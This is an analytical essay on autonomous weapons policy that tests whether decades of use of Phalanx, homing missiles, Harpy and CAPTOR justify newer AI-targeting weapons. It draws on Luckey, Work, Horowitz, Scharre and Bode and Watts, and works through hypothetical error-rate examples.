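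Any of the CCW's 128 parties, including Russia and the United States, can still block a binding protocol in 2028. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but Russia and the United States could stay out of it. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and Russia called discussions elsewhere counterproductive.

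## Does long use of older weapons justify newer ones?

Several of the states that oppose a treaty say existing law is enough. Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that existing practice has settled the matter too. Set out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Phalanx and homing missiles already attack without a person approving each target.
2. Governments widely accept these weapons as lawful.
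3. Newer weapons do not differ from them in any respect that matters.
4. So newer weapons are acceptable too.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made a version of this argument while answering questions after his 2025 talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*. He said that journalists tell him not to open Pandora's box, but that it "was opened a long time ago" with missiles that seek out air-defence radars. He also cited Aegis and the close-in guns on American ships, and spoke of "systems that act out our will autonomously for decades". He argued that trying to close the box again is hopeless.

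A practice can be wrong even if nobody can undo it. Governments have also given up weapons after long use, though such decisions can be fragile. Most governments renounced anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty, after armies had laid them for generations. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left.

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence until 2017, relies more on the historical record. His *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) starts with the American homing torpedo of 1943. He concludes that "eight decades of combat experience" show autonomous functions can make attacks more discriminating "if used appropriately". Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that "basically 40 militaries" have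 deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and gave Phalanx as his example.

Luckey, Work and Horowitz don't claim that every new weapon is acceptable. Luckey wants people to judge "problem by problem" whether a use is ethical and whether somebody takes responsibility for it. Work proposes seven principles for using such weapons. Horowitz mainly warns that rules for new weapons may unintentionally cover old ones. Using old weapons to justify new ones assumes that the two are alike in every way that matters, and people who cite the precedent seldom defend that assumption.

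### Who chose the target

Most homing missiles are a poor precedent because a person has usually chosen what they attack. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre makes this point even about missiles that lock on after launch, since crews still fire them at particular targets. He helped shape the Pentagon's 2012 policy, so he is partly defending its categories, but his account fits how crews normally use these missiles.

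Luckey's own example, the radar-homing missile, shows the difference. Scharre and Horowitz compare the American HARM missile with Harpy, the Israeli munition that searches for radars. HARM has a range of 90 km and flies at more than 1,200 km an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A pilot who fires it without knowing of a radar ahead will probably waste it. Harpy can cover 500 km at 185 km an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long, so its crew can send it to look for radars that nobody has found. The two seekers may work in much the same way, but only Harpy is a precedent for a weapon that finds its own target.

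Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that a radar might be on the roof of a school or hospital, and that nobody controls the missile after launch. This is a real danger, but it comes from what the pilot does not know about the place he is attacking, since the missile still goes to the radar he chose.

The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, is harder to classify. Work says it releases 40 small submunitions, each of which can use laser and infrared sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle. The bomb can cover an area of up to 1,500 by 500 feet. Scharre considers the targets chosen by a human if the pilot has seen a group of enemy vehicles and attacks that group. If the pilot dropped the bomb without knowing what was below, the weapon would be selecting its own targets. Its use in Iraq is therefore a precedent for attacking a known group, but it doesn't settle whether a commander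 may send a weapon to look for one.

Work blurs the question of who selects the target when he writes that American troops "long ago gave weapons their proxy to select and engage targets". He soon adds that the Pentagon classes the weapons in question as semi-autonomous, because a human selects the target or target group. Missiles have also hit ships that nobody selected, such as the freighter Jagvivek in 1988. The US Navy treated that hit as an accident, so it isn't evidence that anyone accepts weapons selecting their own targets.

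Excluding homing weapons removes much of the eight decades of use. Among the American weapons that Work does count as autonomous, the anti-ship Tomahawk never saw combat, and CAPTOR, a mine that releases a torpedo, was meant for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened. The combat record consists mainly of air defences such as Patriot and Phalanx firing at missiles and aircraft, and in two of its 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot shot down friendly jets. The first premise is true of Phalanx in automatic mode, and of Harpy if anyone has used it as advertised, but it is mostly false of homing missiles.

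### What governments have accepted

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) write that supervised defences have existed for decades "without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness". Yet in a footnote they cite the Patriot shootdowns as a real example of a weapon striking the wrong target when perhaps nobody is responsible. So at least some people had questioned whether such weapons were being used appropriately.

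Governments may not have objected to a weapon because they examined it and approved, or because few people looked. The CCW talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, 34 years after Phalanx entered service. Navies publish little about when crews may switch to automatic mode, so other governments cannot judge how carefully crews use it. Bode and Watts argue that people consider air defences unproblematic because they assume strict limits keep a human in control. If they are right, governments have accepted an assumption about how crews operate these weapons rather than the actual practice.

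The law also treats whether a weapon is lawful and whether an attack is lawful as separate questions. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier may not fire it into a crowded market, however long rifles have been in use. The long use of Phalanx is reasonable evidence that a crew can fire such a gun lawfully at sea, but it is little evidence that using the gun's method anywhere else would be lawful.

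Scharre and Horowitz describe the accepted uses as very narrow. The 30 or so countries with supervised defences use them to protect crewed vehicles and bases. The weapons attack objects, not people, and their operators supervise them from close enough to disable them by hand if the software fails. In his earlier article, Scharre adds that these weapons need autonomy because attacks can come too fast for a person to respond. A drone that spends an hour looking for trucks meets few of these conditions, so a government could accept Phalanx and reject the drone without contradicting itself.

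Harpy is a much better precedent for the drone. It protects no crew and nobody needs to supervise it, yet Israel sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China without provoking anything like the present dispute. This is evidence against the claim that governments have accepted only closely supervised defences. But four buyers do not amount to wide acceptance, and Scharre and Horowitz treat Harpy as an isolated exception.

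In a companion piece for CNAS (2014), Scharre asks why states have not built more such weapons if simple autonomy in uncluttered surroundings is so attractive. The technology for a radar-hunting munition was by then several decades old.

Work partly answers this question with the example of LOCAAS, an American munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square km) and attack anything that matched its library of signatures. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, the Pentagon's leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong object was too high, especially if the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let a person check the target, but it would also have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

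Cost may have mattered as much as caution, and Work provides no internal documents. But if long use is evidence of what armed forces consider acceptable, so are their refusals, and the American record includes both.

### Which differences count

The United States accepted CAPTOR but rejected LOCAAS, although both selected their own targets from stored signatures without supervision. The Navy fielded CAPTOR in 1979 as a mine that lay anchored in deep water and listened for submarines. Work rates its risk as extremely low. There was nothing civilian underwater for it to hit, it ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS would have searched land where other vehicles might resemble a missile launcher.

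The Pentagon therefore saw an important difference between two weapons with the same human role: they operated in different surroundings and searched over different distances and lengths of time. Artificial intelligence didn't account for the difference, since neither weapon used a trained neural network. Drones that use cameras to find targets also differ from Phalanx in their surroundings and in how far and how long they search, as well as in what they attack and how engineers built their target recognition.

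Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot understand subtle clues to human intentions. This objection hardly applies to Phalanx, since a missile diving at a ship has no intentions to misread, but it applies fully to a weapon that must determine whether a man running towards a checkpoint is attacking or fleeing.

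Defenders can reply that the differences in newer weapons are improvements. Luckey said there is "no moral high ground" in refusing AI that would let a mine distinguish a school bus from Russian armour, and a hypothetical example lends him some support. If 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles pass along a road in random order, and any of them can set off a simple mine, the chance that its victim is civilian is about 99 per cent. A mine that recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes only 1 per cent of the civilian ones for military would cut that chance to about 53 per cent.

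That is a large improvement, though the mine still destroys a civilian vehicle more often than a military one. An army could easily cancel the gain by laying two of the newer mines where it would have laid one old one, because it thought them safer. The expected number of civilian vehicles destroyed would then rise slightly, from 0.99 to 1.05. The newer mine also compares less favourably with a soldier using a camera and a detonator, or with no mine at all.

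Work cites an analysis from Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused. Human operators made most of these mistakes, but people also made most of the identifications, so this does not show that a machine would have made fewer errors. It does suggest that better identification could prevent many civilian casualties, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision.

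Software that recognises a bus can warn an operator as easily as it can hold back a drone, so its benefits do not always require removing the operator. Luckey answers that large wars will not allow one person per weapon, and that an enemy can defeat a remote-controlled force by jamming its links. Those are serious military reasons, but they are new ones and must be judged separately from Phalanx's history. Anyone who argues that a new seeker is safer than an old one accepts that they differ in a way that matters.

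### A rule that would outlaw ship defence

The resemblance between old and new weapons also supports an argument against regulation. A rule broad enough to cover the new weapons may ban guns that protect sailors from missiles.

Some proposed rules on human control would also ban weapons that have long been in use. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, proposed minimum standards under which a commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have used weapons without such awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone. They are right about this proposal, which, read strictly, would ban artillery shells and fire-and-forget missiles along with the drones that worried its sponsors.

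In their introduction to autonomy in weapons, Scharre and Horowitz argue that a rule covering weapons that have been widely used for decades without significant concerns "almost certainly" misses what is new. That warning may be sound for defining what is new, but it is a weaker test of whether a rule is good, because a weapon can be both old and harmful, like the anti-personnel mines banned by the 1997 mine treaty.

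A treaty can also define autonomous weapons broadly and then permit some uses of them. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that several delegations at the September 2025 talks stressed that including a weapon in the characterisation would not prohibit it. A separate part of the text dealt with prohibitions, and states that still worried about particular weapons could have used an exclusion clause. The Pentagon's directive already defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include Phalanx, but exempts its use in ship defence from senior review.

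The answer does not help with a proposal like the 2014 standards, which set requirements for all attacks instead of defining a category. It also leaves some reasons for caution about definitions. A navy may fear that once a definition covers its gun, later negotiators will tighten the rules. Its government could block that under the CCW, where decisions need consensus, but it might have to stay out of a treaty negotiated elsewhere. But this fear is a reason to draft the permitted uses carefully, and defensive guns against missiles are among the easier uses to describe.

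### A standard that has already slipped

Bode and Watts also see continuity between old and new weapons, but they draw a very different conclusion from it. They argue that air defences have set "problematic precedents", because armed forces came to regard the operator's reduced role as normal, though nobody announced the change as policy. Bode and Watts call the result an unspoken norm, meaning a shared sense of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. They fear it will undercut the talks in Geneva, because diplomats may write a demand for human control into a text when practice has already made the phrase meaningless.

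The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) responds similarly to the claim that "it's too late; everybody's already got the weapons". If machines are already making lethal decisions, he asks, shouldn't that spur efforts to stop them? He sees a reason to act quickly in the same fact that Luckey uses to argue that regulation is hopeless.

Luckey and Work both cite old defences in support of new weapons, which helps to confirm part of this account. But to show that a standard has slipped, somebody would also have to find officials who approved a new weapon with less human control because an older one had made this seem normal. Bode and Watts infer the norm mainly from how air defences developed and how operators work with them. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show the norm's effect on other weapons.

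The US military has also sometimes restricted these weapons. The Pentagon kept LOCAAS out of service, and after the 2003 shootdowns the Army's Patriot crews needed the Air Force's permission to fire. Operators lost their role in air defence largely because missiles left them too little time. A norm that arose for that reason could stay limited to fast attacks, unless people start to cite it without the reason. Bode and Watts want governments to open their operating practices to scrutiny. That would be worth doing even if Bode and Watts are wrong about the norm, because outsiders could then see what other states have been accepting.

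### From a ship to a street

One way to find out which difference matters most is to imagine moving a Phalanx gun from sea to a city, changing one condition at a time. In automatic mode, the gun fires at whatever approaches too fast. It first defends a ship in open ocean, and later defends a base beside a busy street against rockets.

Next, its makers reset it to stop car bombs by firing at cars that do not slow down. Suppose one car in 10,000 is an attacker, and one innocent driver in 500 fails to slow because of bad brakes, confusion or an emergency. The makers then replace the speed test with a camera and a trained network that wrongly flags one innocent car in 5,000. Finally, the army puts the same network on an armed drone that patrols the whole city, where one car in 100,000 is an attacker. If the weapon recognises every attacker, these invented numbers give the following results.

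| Condition changed | Innocent targets for each attacker |
|---|---|
| None: ship at sea, incoming missiles | Almost none |
| Surroundings: base beside a street, incoming rockets | Almost none, but rounds and debris can fall on the town |
| Type of target: approaching cars | 20 |
| Recognition: camera and trained network | 2 |
| Area: drone patrolling the whole city | 20 |

The gun still distinguishes its targets well when it is moved ashore, because few harmless objects fly at a base the way a rocket does. The new danger is that falling rounds could hit people underneath, so the Army's land version of Phalanx fires rounds that destroy themselves. Scharre and Horowitz count the defence of bases against rockets among the uses that states already accept.

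The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article, puts more weight on where a weapon is used. It would extend to autonomous weapons the three orders that air defence crews already use. Under "weapons free" a crew may engage anything not identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight" only what it has identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The article would allow either of the looser orders in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait but require "weapons hold" in downtown Tehran, with a human authorising each attack.

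This is a sensible way to think about a weapon that hunts vehicles, but place alone is not enough. A gun stopping rockets in Tehran could not wait for approval and would have to rely on the exception for self-defence. The strait is normally a busy shipping route, so the article's "minimal" civilian traffic depends on merchant ships having stayed away. Any neutral ferry that remained would count as a permitted target under "weapons free", because nobody would have identified it as friendly.

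The change from rockets to cars matters most. The gun applies the same kind of rule, but innocent drivers now break it 20 times for every attacker. Human Rights Watch's objection about reading intentions applies from here on. The ICRC would forbid the new use because a car is not a military object by nature. The American exemption for defending bases would probably not cover it either, because it only allows firing on equipment and these cars have people in them. Navies faced a milder version of this problem with small boats, and gave Phalanx's operators a camera to identify them.

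Speed is a weaker reason to automate fire against cars than against missiles, though the time available can be similar. A car at 60 km an hour covers 200 metres in 12 seconds, about the time a Phalanx operator has to approve fire at a slow missile. But soldiers can see the driver, wave, or fire a warning shot. They can also gain time by placing a barrier farther down the road, which is impossible with a missile.

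Better recognition then removes nine-tenths of the mistakes, as Luckey would expect, but the patrol raises the number back to where it was. The network is no worse than before, but it looks at many more innocent cars for each attacker. Scharre and Horowitz expect a weapon that moves over a wide area to carry a different level of risk from one that stays in place, and the Pentagon had the same worry about LOCAAS. An operator with a working link could at least stop the drone after its first mistake, while an operator on the ship often has no time to prevent any.

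Some critics would not accept the patrol at any error rate. Horowitz and Scharre report the view that people ought to make decisions about killing because these are moral judgements, even if a machine could comply with the law. Someone who holds this view would object to turning the gun from rockets to cars with people inside, whatever camera it had. The same objection would apply to a missile sent to find and sink any destroyer of a class, even on an ocean with no civilian ships.
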